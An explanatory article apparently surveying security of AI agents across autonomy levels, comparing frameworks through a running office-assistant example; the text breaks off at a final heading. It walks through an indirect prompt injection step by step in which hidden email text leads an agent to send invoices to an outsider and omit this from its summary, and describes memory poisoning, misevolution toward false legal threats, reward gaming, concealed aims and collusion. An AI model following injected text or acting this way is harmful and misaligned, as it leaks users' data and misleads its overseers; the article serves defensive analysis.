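# Security across the autonomy levels of AI agents, from assistants to self-evolving systems

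## Agents, autonomy and self-evolution

An AI agent combines a language model with software that lets the model take a series of steps toward a goal. A language model by itself turns text into more text. The software carries out some of what the model writes, for example by running a program, opening a web page or sending an email. It then feeds the result back to the model, which produces the next step. People use agents to write code, research questions on the web, answer customers and handle office work.

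Agents differ in how much they may do on their own, and researchers have proposed several scales for grading this autonomy. Some agents wait for a person to approve each action, while others work unattended for hours. Many retain nothing when a task ends, but some keep notes, write new tools for their own use or retrain their underlying model. These freedoms make agents useful, but they also give attackers new places to interfere and let ordinary mistakes spread further.

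### The loop and the parts of an agent

Most agents repeat the same cycle of reading, reasoning, acting and observing. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this cycle in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The software first builds a prompt, the text that the model will read, from standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request. The model then either answers the user, which ends the cycle, or requests a tool, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. If it requests a tool, the software runs the tool, adds the output to the end of the prompt and sends the whole text to the model again. A single question can lead to hundreds of tool calls, and a coding agent's main output is often the files it has changed on the user's machine rather than its final message.

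The prompt cannot grow forever, because every model has a context window, a limit on the amount of text it can process at once. When a conversation passes a set length, Codex replaces the history with a shorter version. At each step, the model has only the information training left in its weights (the numbers that determine its behavior) and whatever the software includes in the prompt. If an agent seems to remember last week's conversation, some program stored a record of it and put that record back into the prompt.

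Engineers call the software around the model the harness. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a university textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, describes an agent as the model plus the harness. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, reports that the term "harness engineering" entered circulation only in February 2026. It defines the harness as everything except the model: the loop, the tools, context management and the safety controls. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026), a policy post by the company behind the Claude models, uses "harness" only for instructions and guardrails and counts tools and the environment separately. The wider definition suits a security analysis better, because an attacker may reach instructions, memory and tools without touching the model. Anthropic also warns that a well-trained model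 can still be exploited through a badly configured harness or an overly permissive tool.

The loop also separates an agent from simpler systems. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) argues that a system without it answers once and stops, so it is a text generator, not an agent. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* draws an older distinction between workflows and agents. A programmer fixes a workflow's sequence of steps in advance and the model works within it, whereas in an agent the model's output determines the next step. A programmer can list everything a workflow might do before it runs, but this is much harder for an agent.

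### One office assistant in five stages

A company might give an employee in its accounts department an assistant that at first only answers questions about email. The employee pastes in a long exchange with a supplier, asks what the supplier wants, and reads the reply. Strictly speaking, this answering assistant is not yet an agent. A wrong reply causes harm only if the employee acts on it.

The company then connects the assistant to the mailbox and allows it to send messages. The assistant is now an acting agent. It runs the loop, and its output includes changes in the world, some of them irreversible. How much it does alone still depends on its settings. In Anthropic's products, for instance, a user can let the agent read a calendar freely but require approval before it sends an invitation. Anthropic also reports that when a task takes dozens of actions, users sometimes stop paying attention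 to repeated approval requests. An acting agent may therefore have less supervision than its settings suggest.

Next the assistant becomes a remembering agent by keeping notes, such as which invoice format each supplier wants, and reading them in later conversations. Without notes, each session (one continuous conversation, up to a reset) starts from the same state, so closing it clears whatever went wrong in it. An error or a planted falsehood saved in the notes can persist into later sessions.

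After some weeks of chasing late payments, the assistant writes a procedure that finds overdue invoices, drafts a reminder and sends it. The reminders bring in money, so the assistant saves the procedure and runs it again the next month. A stored procedure or piece of code like this is called a skill, and nobody at the company has reviewed this one. The assistant is now a self-evolving agent. Besides its skills, such an agent may change its memory, instructions, workflow (the order in which it does things), program code and model weights.

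Finally, the assistants in sales and purchasing load the reminder skill too. Together the assistants form an agent population, and a flaw in the skill now affects three departments, although the skill came from experience in only one of them.

The five stages are ordered for explanation, but real systems mix them, and few products pass through them in turn. A coding agent can have powerful tools and no lasting memory. A group of agents can exchange messages without any of them changing over time. In the Absolute Zero method, a single model invents coding tasks, solves them and trains itself on the results, so it changes its own weights without having lasting memory or exchanging messages with other agents. Self-evolution also comes in degrees. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two open-source agent frameworks, OpenClaw, where self-evolution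 is an addition to the design, and Hermes, where the design depends on it.

### What counts as self-evolution

Lin and colleagues set three conditions, all of which a system must meet. First, feedback, whether a score, a written critique or the outcome of a task, must guide the changes toward better performance. Second, the changes must last beyond the session. Third, the agent must decide when and what to change without a person approving each step, though people may still set outer limits, such as which parts are open to change. Familiar types of system meet or fail these conditions as follows.

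| Type of system, with an example | Feedback guides the changes | Changes outlast the session | No approval of each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static agent (ChatGPT) | no | no | no |
| Agent that appends to its memory without selection (MemGPT) | no | yes | yes |
| Model that developers tune on human ratings (InstructGPT) | yes | yes | no |
| Agent that stores critiques of its own failures (Reflexion) | yes | yes | yes |
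| Agent that writes reusable skills (Voyager) | yes | yes | yes |

By this test, the office assistant begins to evolve only when results determine what it keeps in its notebook, so merely saving what it reads does not count as evolving.

Other papers define "self-evolving" differently. *Zombie Agents* (Yang, He et al., 2026) uses the term for agents that only accumulate memory, with their weights fixed. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (Gao, Geng et al., 2025) requires changes that come from experience, persist and involve some self-initiated learning, but it sets no rigid threshold. It describes a range from "proto-evolution", such as repeated prompting with feedback, to "strong self-evolution", in which an agent diagnoses and rebuilds itself, and it treats full autonomy as an aspiration and not yet the norm. The definition affects how widely a result applies. An experiment on agents that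 are "self-evolving" in the *Zombie Agents* sense is evidence about accumulated memory, and it may have little bearing on an agent that rewrites its code.

A short formula describes the process. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, write it as

θ' = f(θ, τ, r)

θ (theta) stands for all the parts that the agent can change. Shao and colleagues list four: model, memory, tools and workflow. τ (tau) is the step-by-step record of what the agent observed and did during a task, and r is the feedback, which can come from outside or from the agent's own evaluation of its work. The function f turns θ, τ and r into θ', the changed parts that the agent uses for its next task. For the office assistant, τ is the log of searches and reminders, r is the news that customers paid, and θ' is the old θ plus one skill. The rule then applies again with θ' in place of θ, and the resulting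 sequence of versions is the agent's lineage. The rule that Yang and colleagues give for memory omits r and produces new notes from the old notes and the latest session.

The formula shows three places where security problems can arise. The record τ contains text that outsiders wrote, such as customers' emails, so an outsider can influence θ' without any access to θ. The feedback r can reward harmful behavior. Designers normally choose f to maximize the agent's total usefulness over many tasks, and Shao and colleagues note that usefulness is typically measured as a function of performance. If a reminder that falsely threatens a lawsuit brings in payments faster than a polite one, r is higher for the threat, and nothing in the rule penalizes the threat unless a designer has added a penalty. Lin and colleagues add that f can itself belong to θ, in which case the agent can alter the procedure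 by which it judges and adopts its own changes, including any safety check inside it.

Which part of θ changes also matters. A person can read a note or a skill and delete it. Changes to weights are spread over a very large number of values, and Lin and colleagues point out that nobody can roll them back as precisely. A developer who has kept an earlier copy of the model can restore it, but loses everything useful the model has learned since.

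### Attacks, and failures without an attacker

Whether an agent is secure depends on who attacks it, so security researchers begin with a threat model, which describes the attacker, the channel they use and their goal. In Yang and colleagues' threat model, the attacker cannot see or alter the agent's model, memory or tools, and can only publish web pages that the agent might read while working for an honest user. The attacker aims to get text into the agent's memory that later causes an unauthorized action, such as sending out private data, without disrupting ordinary tasks. For the office assistant, the attacker in a similar threat model might be an outsider who can email the company and wants copies of its invoices. The outsider could try indirect prompt injection, which hides instructions in material the agent reads.

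Lin and colleagues sort attackers by the channel they control:

- the ordinary user interface
- documents, web pages and other data that the agent retrieves
- the scores or other feedback that steer its changes
- the supply of models, data and tools before deployment
- other agents

Not every agent exposes all of these. Feedback is a channel for lasting influence only if the agent changes itself in response, and other agents are a channel only if they exchange messages or skills with it. A threat model for an acting agent therefore goes out of date as soon as its owner lets it write and keep its own skills.

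Agents can also cause harm when nobody attacks them. An acting agent may misread a request and send the right file to the wrong customer. A self-evolving agent may drift, as the assistant that learned to threaten lawsuits did through routine work and honest feedback. Shao and colleagues call this kind of harmful change misevolution. A filter that catches malicious emails does not stop an agent from learning a bad lesson from genuine ones.

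The boundary is not always sharp, however. Shao and colleagues also count it as misevolution when an agent adopts code with a hidden backdoor from a public repository. Someone wrote that code with malicious intent, even if they were not targeting this agent.

### Refusal rate and attack success rate

Experiments on agent safety often report a refusal rate, the share of harmful requests that an agent declines, and an attack success rate, the share of attacks that produce the harmful result. Suppose testers send the office assistant 100 requests to write fraudulent emails. It declines 70, writes a convincing email for 20, and tries the other 10 but produces something useless. Its refusal rate is 70% and its attack success rate is 20%.

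The refusal rate and the attack success rate need not add up to 100%, because an agent can comply with a request but fail to carry it out. Shao and colleagues used 160 requests for malicious code and had another model score each response: 0 for a clear refusal, 1 for irrelevant code, 5 for partly working code, 8 for mostly correct code and 10 for fully working malware. Only a 0 counts as a refusal. The refusal rate thus measures whether an agent goes along with a request, while the attack success rate also depends on its skill, so a clumsy agent can look safe if only attack success is measured. In an indirect prompt injection, the user's request is harmless and there is nothing in it to refuse, so researchers rely mainly on the attack success rate.

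That rate has no standard definition. Yang and colleagues define it as the share of later, unrelated tasks in which the agent carries out the planted command. The number of tries matters even more. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) calculate that an attack with a 1% chance per try has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries (1 − 0.99³⁹² ≈ 0.98). They took the figure of 392 from an earlier study, which reported 89% for its own method of getting past a model's refusals and 31% for a rival method. That study had picked the best of 392 responses per request for its own method but taken a single response for the rival.

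The judge can also distort the result. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems that each fail half the time and a judge that assesses 80% of each system's responses correctly. Because the judge errs in different directions on the two systems, the expected measured failure rates are 46% for one and 60% for the other.

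## How autonomy is divided into levels

Engineers graded the autonomy of machines long before AI agents existed. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting a company's agents by risk, traces the practice to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for remotely operated undersea equipment. It also cites the Society of Automotive Engineers' driving levels as an example of a scale that can serve as a basis for regulation. AI agents have no agreed scale of this kind. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) warns that without one, a single rule may burden simple agents that run fixed workflows while leaving independent ones with too little oversight.

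Four scales from 2025 and 2026 are the most useful for security. They measure different things, so an agent near the top of one can be in the middle of another.

### What each scale measures

*A Survey on Autonomy-Induced Security Risks in Large Model-Based Agents* (Su, Luo et al., 2025) grades agents by capability on five levels taken from Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" framework. A Level 1 agent, such as a simple FAQ bot, follows fixed scripts, keeps no internal state and poses little risk. Level 2 agents, such as Siri or Alexa, have limited memory and some planning, which expose them to prompt injection and deliberately ambiguous requests. A Level 3 agent plans, acts through tools and adjusts its plan to the results, so it can also misuse tools, act on poisoned memory or go wrong during a long task. A Level 4 agent reviews its failures and revises its own strategies, and it may learn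 to game its reward or reinforce its own errors. Level 5 is a still hypothetical lifelong assistant with lasting goals and human values. Its characteristic threat is "pseudo-alignment", cooperative behavior that conceals other aims.

The definition of that top level combines how much freedom an agent has with a good outcome, so the scale has no separate level for a fully autonomous agent with bad aims, the kind a security analyst would most want to place. Su and colleagues are also inconsistent about where coordination between agents begins. Their description of Level 4 includes it, but their summary table first lists it, with its risks of collusion and cascading failure, at Level 5.

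Su and colleagues use a formula to explain why new capabilities bring new kinds of threat. They model an agent as seeking the highest total reward while keeping each kind of harm within a budget:

maximize E[Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ)] subject to E[Σ γᵗ Cᵢ(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ dᵢ for every i

Here sₜ is the state at step t, aₜ is the agent's action, R is the reward, Cᵢ measures one kind of harm, and dᵢ is the most of that harm the designer will accept. E is the average over everything that might happen, and γ, a number below 1, gives later steps less weight. Memory enlarges the set of possible states, since s now includes the agent's notes, and tools enlarge the set of possible actions. Self-modification changes how one state leads to the next, so the results of testing the agent's behavior last month may not hold today. The formula covers only the harms the designer has thought to list.

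Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, grade agents by how much control the model has over the program. In a "simple processor", the program only prints the model's output. In a "router", the model picks among branches a developer wrote. In a "tool call", it chooses a tool and its inputs. A "multi-step agent" also decides whether to continue, and a "fully autonomous agent" writes and runs new code. Mitchell and colleagues argue that security changes at this last level. Below it, developers control which code the agent can reach, so they can, for example, block communication with third parties. An agent that writes and runs its own code can open breaches that no developer foresaw.

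However, the boundary of that last level is unclear. In the text, Mitchell and colleagues reserve "fully autonomous" for systems that can write and execute code "beyond predefined constraints", but their table requires only that the model create and execute new code. A coding agent that writes and runs a short script in a sealed test environment therefore meets the table's definition but not the text's.

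Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, grade by the role left to the user:

- Level 1, operator: the user directs the work and calls on the agent for help.
- Level 2, collaborator: user and agent share the planning and the tasks, and the user can take over at any time.
- Level 3, consultant: the agent leads and asks the user for expertise and preferences.
- Level 4, approver: the agent turns to the user only when it is stuck or needs consent for a consequential action.
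- Level 5, observer: the user can watch, and can switch the agent off, but cannot otherwise intervene.

Feng and colleagues treat an agent's level of autonomy as a design decision, separate from its capability. To show this, they present one agent at all five levels and change only how the user and the agent divide the work. The model, tools, computer and request (a report on the economic impact of generative AI) stay the same.

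Their proposed test fits this definition poorly. In the web version, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, testers first let the agent work alone, then give it increasing user help until it reaches a set success rate. The minimum help it needs determines its level, but that depends largely on its capability. A very capable agent designed to ask permission at every step could pass the first round if the testers lifted that requirement and fail if they did not.

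### Thinking, acting and joining a group

The fourth scale, the Hierarchical Autonomy Evolution framework, deals most directly with attacks. *From Thinker to Society* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) divides agents into three levels by kind of activity: cognition, execution and collective.

A Level 1 agent, the "thinker", reads, reasons, plans and remembers. Attackers can target it with indirect prompt injection. They can also steer its reasoning, which Zhang and colleagues call cognitive hijacking, such as through role play or a conversation that gradually turns harmful. A third threat is memory corruption, in which false or malicious text in the agent's notes or reference documents distorts its later work.

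At Level 2, the "doer" has tools. It can become a confused deputy, which means an outsider tricks it into using its permissions on the outsider's behalf. Tool abuse means using a legitimate tool for a harmful purpose, such as using an email tool for phishing. Environmental damage ranges from deleted data to faulty factory controls and robot accidents. The subtlest threat is the unsafe action chain, in which every step looks harmless. For example, a banking agent may be allowed to read a customer's transactions and send email, but it leaks private data if it emails those transactions to a stranger.

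Level 3 is the "society", in which agents exchange messages and divide up work. Agents can collude by splitting a harmful job into parts that each look innocent. Malicious instructions can spread like a virus when each infected agent passes them on. If one agent fails or is overloaded, it can also bring down others that depend on it, which Zhang and colleagues call systemic collapse.

Zhang and colleagues classify indirect prompt injection by its underlying weakness. They argue that it belongs to Level 1 because the agent fails to separate instructions from data, even though the damage comes through Level 2 tools. Yet they also give this failure as the root cause of confused deputy attacks, which they place at Level 2. A defender who uses the levels as a checklist will therefore find the same flaw under two names.

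In the framework, the levels form a "Cognition-Execution-Diffusion" chain, in which a wrong belief leads to a wrong action, which then spreads. In Zhang and colleagues' example, a poisoned document misleads an agent, which then writes and runs a malicious script and emails it to other agents. The office assistant could fail similarly. A forged email could lead it to record that the company has a new bank account, and its next reminders would tell customers to pay into that account. Once the account number is part of the shared reminder skill, the sales assistant would send it out too.

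This chain is a hypothetical scenario. Zhang and colleagues support the step from belief to action with AgentDojo, a 2024 benchmark in which injected instructions led GPT-4o to carry out malicious tool calls at rates of up to 47.7%. They describe no experiment that follows one attack through all three levels, and they list the lack of such tests among the field's gaps.

A failure can also occur when no agent believes anything false. In an example from the survey by Zhang and colleagues, one agent discloses an employee's flight and another discloses a payment, each within its privacy rules, and someone who combines the two can work out where the employee is. This example contradicts their description of deficient cognition as "the root cause of failure further down the line".

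### Four classes of impact

Zhang and colleagues also sort attacks by their consequences, into four classes that they present as a guide to severity:

- Cognitive bypass is a passing effect, such as a harmful answer in one conversation, that leaves nothing behind.
- State corruption poisons the agent's memory or reference material, so it affects later conversations too.
- A reality breach causes harm outside the model, such as deleted files, lost money, stolen data or a misdirected machine.
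- A systemic cascade spreads from agent to agent or sets off failures across a whole system.

The classes usefully separate passing effects from lasting ones, since only a bypass ends with the session. As a measure of severity, though, they add little to the levels. Zhang and colleagues apply them to 46 entries from the research literature. All 13 entries at Level 2 are breaches and all 16 at Level 3 are cascades, so the class adds information only at Level 1, where the 17 entries divide into 11 bypasses and 6 corruptions.

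Two papers each appear in two classes. InjecAgent, a benchmark of indirect prompt injection against agents with tools, appears under both bypass and breach. *Not What You've Signed Up For*, a 2023 paper on indirect prompt injection, appears under both bypass and cascade, the two ends of the scale. The classes can overlap because they use separate criteria: how long an effect lasts, whether it reaches the outside world, and whether it spreads. The forged bank account, for example, is a corruption, a breach and a cascade.

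The classes do not measure risk either. Estimating risk requires the likelihood that an attack succeeds against a particular agent and the size of the resulting harm, and the table gives neither in comparable form. Its evaluation column mixes attack success rates with response times, retrieval accuracy and detection scores. Some entries are not attacks, such as OSWorld and WebArena, which test ordinary computer and web tasks, and ICLScan, which is a method for detecting backdoors. The order of the classes can also mislead, because a cascade ranks above a breach even when it does less harm. For example, a self-spreading message that makes a thousand agents add a harmless sentence to their emails would rank above an attack that makes one agent wipe a hospital's only backups.

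### Two claims in the framework's name and pitch

Su and colleagues matched capabilities, risks and levels of autonomy nine months before Zhang and colleagues, who describe their own framework as the first to categorize threats to agents systematically by degree of autonomy. Zhang and colleagues' comparison table contradicts that claim, because it lists the earlier work under an "autonomy" heading, with five levels. In the table, they also fault the earlier work for concentrating on single agents, though its list of risks includes collusion and cascading failure. Zhang and colleagues do add a separate level for groups of agents and a much fuller account of the threats at that level.

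The word "evolution" in the framework's name can also be misleading. It refers to the growth of autonomy from one level to the next, and none of the three levels covers agents that change themselves. The paper's section on future directions does not add such a level. It discusses security in practical applications such as software supply chains, agents that run scientific experiments, and the combination of defenses. It mentions self-change only in a remark that attackers already have a "self-evolutionary capability".

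The framework includes self-changing agents only as examples of other things. It uses Reflexion and Voyager, both self-evolving by Lin and colleagues' test, to illustrate Level 1 reasoning. It discusses CoMAS, a system in which agents improve by rewarding one another, under collusion at Level 3. An analyst who follows the levels will therefore find threats to an agent's memory and tools, but won't be prompted to ask how an attack today might change the agent that runs next month. Lin and colleagues make a similar complaint that surveys of agent security generally analyze a fixed design at a single point in time.

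### The office assistant on four scales

The table below places the office assistant on each scale as it gains new freedoms. From the second stage on, the employee is assumed to set the task and then only approve outgoing messages.

| Stage of the office assistant | Su and colleagues (capability) | Zhang and colleagues (activity) | Mitchell and colleagues (control of program) | Feng and colleagues (user's role) |
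|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers questions about a pasted email | 1 | 1, cognition | Simple processor | 1, operator |
| Reads the mailbox and sends messages | 3 | 2, execution | Multi-step agent | 4, approver |
| Keeps notes between sessions | 3 | 2, execution | Multi-step agent | 4, approver |
| Writes and saves the reminder skill | 4 | 2, execution | Fully autonomous if the skill is code, otherwise multi-step | 4, approver |
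| Shares the skill with two other assistants | 4 or 5 | 3, collective | No separate level | 4, approver |

A few of these placements are approximate. For example, Su and colleagues describe Level 1 agents as following fixed rules. Language models do not do this, but none of the other levels fits an assistant without memory or tools.

The scales disagree most about the reminder skill. It moves the assistant up a level on Su and colleagues' scale, while on Mitchell and colleagues' scale its effect depends on whether the skill consists of code or written instructions. It doesn't change the assistant's level on the other two. When the assistant starts keeping notes, its level stays the same on all four scales, although this step lets a planted falsehood outlast the conversation. Su and colleagues introduce lasting memory at the same level as tools, and Zhang and colleagues introduce it one level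 below tools, so an assistant that already has tools gains memory without moving up.

The scales also don't always reflect changes in settings that could turn a minor mishap into a serious one. If the employee stops approving messages, the assistant moves toward Level 5 on Feng and colleagues' scale but stays where it was on the other three. If the company lets it delete files, its level doesn't change on any of the four scales, because it already had tools.

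### The case against a single ladder

These gaps illustrate a more general objection, that one ladder merges several dimensions. One such ladder is the *Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix* from the cloud company Amazon Web Services (AWS), which has four "scopes", illustrated with a meeting scheduler. In Scope 1, the agent only looks up free times. In Scope 2, it prepares an invitation and waits for approval. In Scope 3, a person starts the task and the agent sends the invitation itself. In Scope 4, the agent reads in the meeting notes that people agreed to meet again and arranges the meeting unprompted.

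Huang (2025), in *Enhancing the Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix*, objects that this progression treats what an agent can do to data and how independently it works as one thing. One of Huang's examples is a fraud-detection agent that searches payment records around the clock and starts its own investigations, but cannot change anything. Its main danger is a mass leak of customer data. An agent that can delete files, but only after a person approves each deletion, might instead destroy needed data if that person doesn't read the requests carefully. The fraud agent is more independent but the file agent has more power over data, so they can't be ranked on a single scale. The fraud agent also needs limits on its searches, whereas the file agent needs backups.

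Huang's remedy is a grid with three rows (read-only, write-only, and read and write) and three columns (low, medium and high independence). Huang then multiplies the row number by the column number to get a risk score, which puts all agents on a single scale again and describes them less well than the grid does. The fraud agent scores 1 × 3 = 3. A write-only agent that needs approval for everything scores 2 × 1 = 2, so the fraud agent is rated as riskier, although Huang calls it "inherently lower risk". An agent that can both read and delete, under full approval, scores 3 × 1 = 3, the same as the fraud agent.

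Feng and colleagues had already drawn a similar distinction. They use "agency" to mean what an agent's tools allow it to do, and "autonomy" to mean how far it works without its user. An agent that can use only a calculator but runs unwatched all day has little agency and much autonomy, while one that has many tools but keeps asking for feedback has more agency and less autonomy. The objection doesn't apply to their scale, which is meant to measure only autonomy, so a level on it doesn't indicate how much damage an agent could do. Confusingly, Huang uses "agency level" for what Feng and colleagues call autonomy.

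NVIDIA's *Agentic Autonomy Levels and Security* classifies systems by how predictable their execution is and considers their tools separately. Its four levels range from a single call to a model (Level 0) to a system that freely decides what to do next (Level 3). At Levels 1 and 2, an engineer can list every route that data might take and check whether untrusted text can reach a sensitive tool. At Level 3, the program contains loops, and the number of routes grows exponentially with the number of steps. With three options at each of ten steps, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 routes.

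NVIDIA concludes that risk lies mostly in an agent's tools, and that higher autonomy makes risk harder to assess but does not in itself increase it. Mitchell and colleagues, however, hold that risks to people increase as users give up more control. The two positions are closer than they look, because Mitchell and colleagues' highest autonomy level includes a powerful tool, the ability to write and run code. Without that tool, an unpredictable agent can do much less harm, though it can still mislead people who rely on its answers.

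Autonomy scales also tend to include reversibility in their levels. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026), which gives autonomy and agency a five-level scale each, treats reversibility as a property of the action and not of who authorizes it. Deleting a file with no backup is irreversible whether or not a person approved it. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) instead builds reversibility into its levels, so that it declines as permitted autonomy rises. The paper's own example shows why this needs care. A coding agent's changes to a shared code repository can usually be undone, but an agent's commands to a chemical plant cannot, even if both agents work under the same supervision.

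The main contribution of Zheng and colleagues at ExxonMobil is to separate what an agent can do from what an organization allows it to do, with a five-level scale for each. The agent's capability sets an upper limit, and the organization chooses a permitted level at or below it, according to the risk. The office assistant might be able to handle the whole collection of late payments, while the company permits it only to draft letters. The gap between the two levels matters for security because an attacker who gets around the permission can use the agent's full capability.

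Levels remain in use despite these objections, partly because they are easy to apply. Zheng and colleagues limit the number of levels so that lawyers and risk managers can apply them as well as engineers, and they warn that staff may ignore a framework that is too complex. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026), a study of how agents might escape civilian control, names five dimensions of autonomy: the length of tasks, the range of actions, the openness of the environment, the authority that people delegate, and the ability to create other agents. It argues that risk comes from combinations of these dimensions and avoids a general autonomy score, yet it still sorts its scenarios into five forms of autonomy, from advice to changing how other agents receive authority. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (2026) uses no levels and describes each threat by the part of the system it affects,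 the boundary it crosses, the security property it violates, and the arrangement of agents in which researchers tested it.

Self-change also needs its own scale. Of the four main scales, only Su and colleagues' has a level for it, and that level covers everything from a stored critique to a change in the agent's goals. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) divides self-change more finely, by depth. The shallowest changes affect assets such as tools, skills and memory, which an agent can add or replace one at a time. The office assistant's reminder skill is one such change. Deeper changes affect the architecture, meaning the harness, the workflow and the way agents work together. The deepest changes alter the model's weights.

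## How untrusted text becomes action once an assistant has tools

An attacker can do little through an assistant that only answers questions, beyond making it produce false text or show text to the wrong person. Suppose a supplier hides a line in an email, in white letters on a white background, telling any AI system to call the supplier's prices the lowest on the market. An employee pastes the email, including the hidden line, into the office assistant, which praises the prices in its summary. The company may then make a bad purchase. Outsiders who can use an assistant directly, as customers do with a support chatbot, may also coax it into repeating confidential material from its prompt.

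Once the assistant can search the mailbox and send messages, a hidden line can set off actions that nobody at the company asked for.

### From a hidden instruction to a tool call

Suppose an outsider wants copies of the company's invoices and sends the accounts department an ordinary question about a delivery. Further down, the email contains a passage written for the assistant, which presents sending last month's invoices to an outside address as part of its job. The attack then runs through the agent's normal loop:

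1. The employee asks for a summary of the morning's mail.
2. The model requests the mailbox tool, and the harness adds the new emails to the prompt, including the outsider's passage.
3. The model processes the whole prompt to produce the next step. If the passage influences it strongly enough, that step is a search for invoices.
4. The harness runs the search, which the assistant has permission to do, and adds the invoices to the prompt.
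5. The model requests an email to the outsider with the invoices attached, and the harness sends it.
6. The model writes the summary, perhaps without mentioning the invoices.

The outsider never logged in to anything, the employee's request was innocent, and every tool worked as designed. If the employee has to approve outgoing messages and reads them before approving, the attack stops at step 5.

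Untrusted text can also arrive by routes other than email. *Security Attack and Defense Strategies for Autonomous Agent Frameworks* (Xu and Chen, 2026) describes tool-return injection, in which an attacker manipulates what a tool sends back, such as search results. Long tasks make this easier because the agent reads tool output repeatedly, and each reading gives the attacker another opportunity. Text can also enter through the harness. In the OpenClaw framework, the harness assembles the prompt from lists of tools and skills, files in the agent's workspace and details of the session, so anyone who can alter one of those files can insert text into the prompt. An injection that ends up in the agent's notes can persist after the session ends, and one that influences a saved skill can become code.

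### Why the model cannot reliably tell commands from data

Older software had a similar problem. If a website pastes a visitor's name into a database command, a visitor can type a name that contains another command. Programmers solved this by sending the command and the name to the database separately, so that the database never interprets the name as a command.

A language model has no such separation. Xu and Chen explain that the harness joins trusted instructions and untrusted data into a single context window, and that the model often cannot reliably distinguish them. The harness can label each part, and developers can train the model to give the company's instructions priority over text in an email. But the labels are also text, and the priority is a tendency the model learned from examples. It usually holds, but nothing in the program enforces it.

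Even a perfect label would not settle every case, because useful work often requires the assistant to act on what an outsider writes. The employee might say "deal with the supplier's questions" when the supplier's email asks for a missing invoice and also for everyone else's invoices. The assistant should send only the missing invoice, because that is all the employee would want it to send.

Many defenses nevertheless work on the text itself. Filters scan for suspicious instructions, and delimiters mark where outside material begins and ends. These measures stop crude attacks, but attackers can adapt to them. Xu and Chen cite ChatInject, an attack that exploits the structured templates in which models receive conversations, and PISmith, which uses reinforcement learning to find stronger injections automatically. A filter that blocks every known injection may therefore miss new ones.

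### The confused deputy

The programmer Norm Hardy introduced the term "confused deputy" in 1988 with a story about a compiler. The compiler had permission to write to a protected folder that held both its usage statistics and the billing records. A user without permission to change the billing records asked the compiler to save output under the name of the billing file, and the compiler overwrote the records.

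The office assistant is in a similar position when it emails the invoices. The outsider has no access to the mailbox, but the assistant does. An ordinary permission check does not help, because the assistant is allowed to search and send. In *사상 최대 8조4000억 무단 인출, AI 사용했을까*, a column on AI and company liability, the Korean lawyer Lee Kwang-wook (이광욱, 2026) concludes that a company must check both who is connected and whether it has allowed what the account is doing.

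Hardy's compiler could have avoided the mistake by checking whether the user had the right to write to the billing file. An agent could similarly check whose instructions led to each action, but this is hard to determine when the user's request and the outsider's email have both shaped the model's output.

### Harmless steps that add up

Checks on single actions also miss unsafe chains of actions. In the invoice theft, searching and sending are each routine, so a guard that examines each tool call separately would have to block one of them or let the theft through.

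A guard that tracks earlier steps can do better. It might forbid messages to unfamiliar addresses once the assistant has opened invoices in a session. This rule would have stopped the outsider, but it would also stop the employee from sending an invoice to a new customer. The more history such a guard uses, the more legitimate sequences of steps its designers have to anticipate.

A chain of actions can cause harm without an attacker. If asked to tidy the mailbox, the assistant might move messages older than a year to an archive. If later asked to free up storage, it might empty the archive. Each step could be reasonable, but together they could destroy records the company must keep for tax purposes. Zhang and colleagues make the related point that a model's invented fact, which is only misinformation in a chatbot, can lead to an irreversible operation once the model has tools.

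### Three abilities that make theft possible

The invoice theft depended on the assistant's ability to read private mail, read text from outsiders, and send messages. The programmer Simon Willison named this combination the "lethal trifecta" in 2025. Removing any one of the three abilities blocks this attack, but each removal has a different drawback.

| Ability removed | Why the theft fails | What the company loses | What an attacker could still do |
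|---|---|---|---|
| Reading private mail | The assistant has nothing confidential to send | Answers that draw on past correspondence | Have it send fraudulent messages in the company's name |
| Reading outside text | The outsider cannot get instructions to the model | Help with mail from customers and suppliers | Little, unless outside text arrives by another route |
| Sending messages | The invoices cannot leave | Automatic replies and reminders | Distort summaries, or delete mail if the assistant can |

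The table is hard to apply in practice. A mailbox alone gives an assistant the first two abilities, since private mail includes messages from strangers. Restricting the assistant to mail from colleagues helps, but colleagues forward outsiders' emails. "Sending" also covers more than email. An assistant that can open any web page can leak data by including it in the address it requests, which the site's owner can read. It can also leak data through shared documents and calendar invitations.

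If the assistant reads an outsider's email in the morning, that text may still be in the prompt when the employee switches on sending in the afternoon. The company has to keep the abilities separate for the whole session, or clear the prompt before it grants the missing one.

### What an injection rate measures

AgentDojo showed that injections worked on GPT-4o, a capable model from 2024, when it was doing realistic office tasks. That result is not an estimate for the models of late 2026. An injection success rate for a current model is meaningful only alongside the test conditions, including how many tries the attackers had and whether they could adapt their text after a failure.

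As with other attacks, repeated injection attempts are more likely to succeed than a single one. If an outsider sends the assistant a different injection on each of 250 working days, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 22% if the attempts are independent. Real attempts are not fully independent, since a model that resists one wording will probably resist similar ones, but an attacker who learns from failures can do better than 22%.

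The injection success rate for a product can also differ from the rate measured for its model. The harness may lower the rate by filtering incoming text or holding messages until a person approves them. The product may also connect the model to tools that the testers never tried. The rate also doesn't measure how large the loss from a successful injection would be. An assistant that follows one injection in ten but can only draft replies may be safer than one that follows one in a thousand and can make payments.

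### Limits that do not depend on the model's judgment

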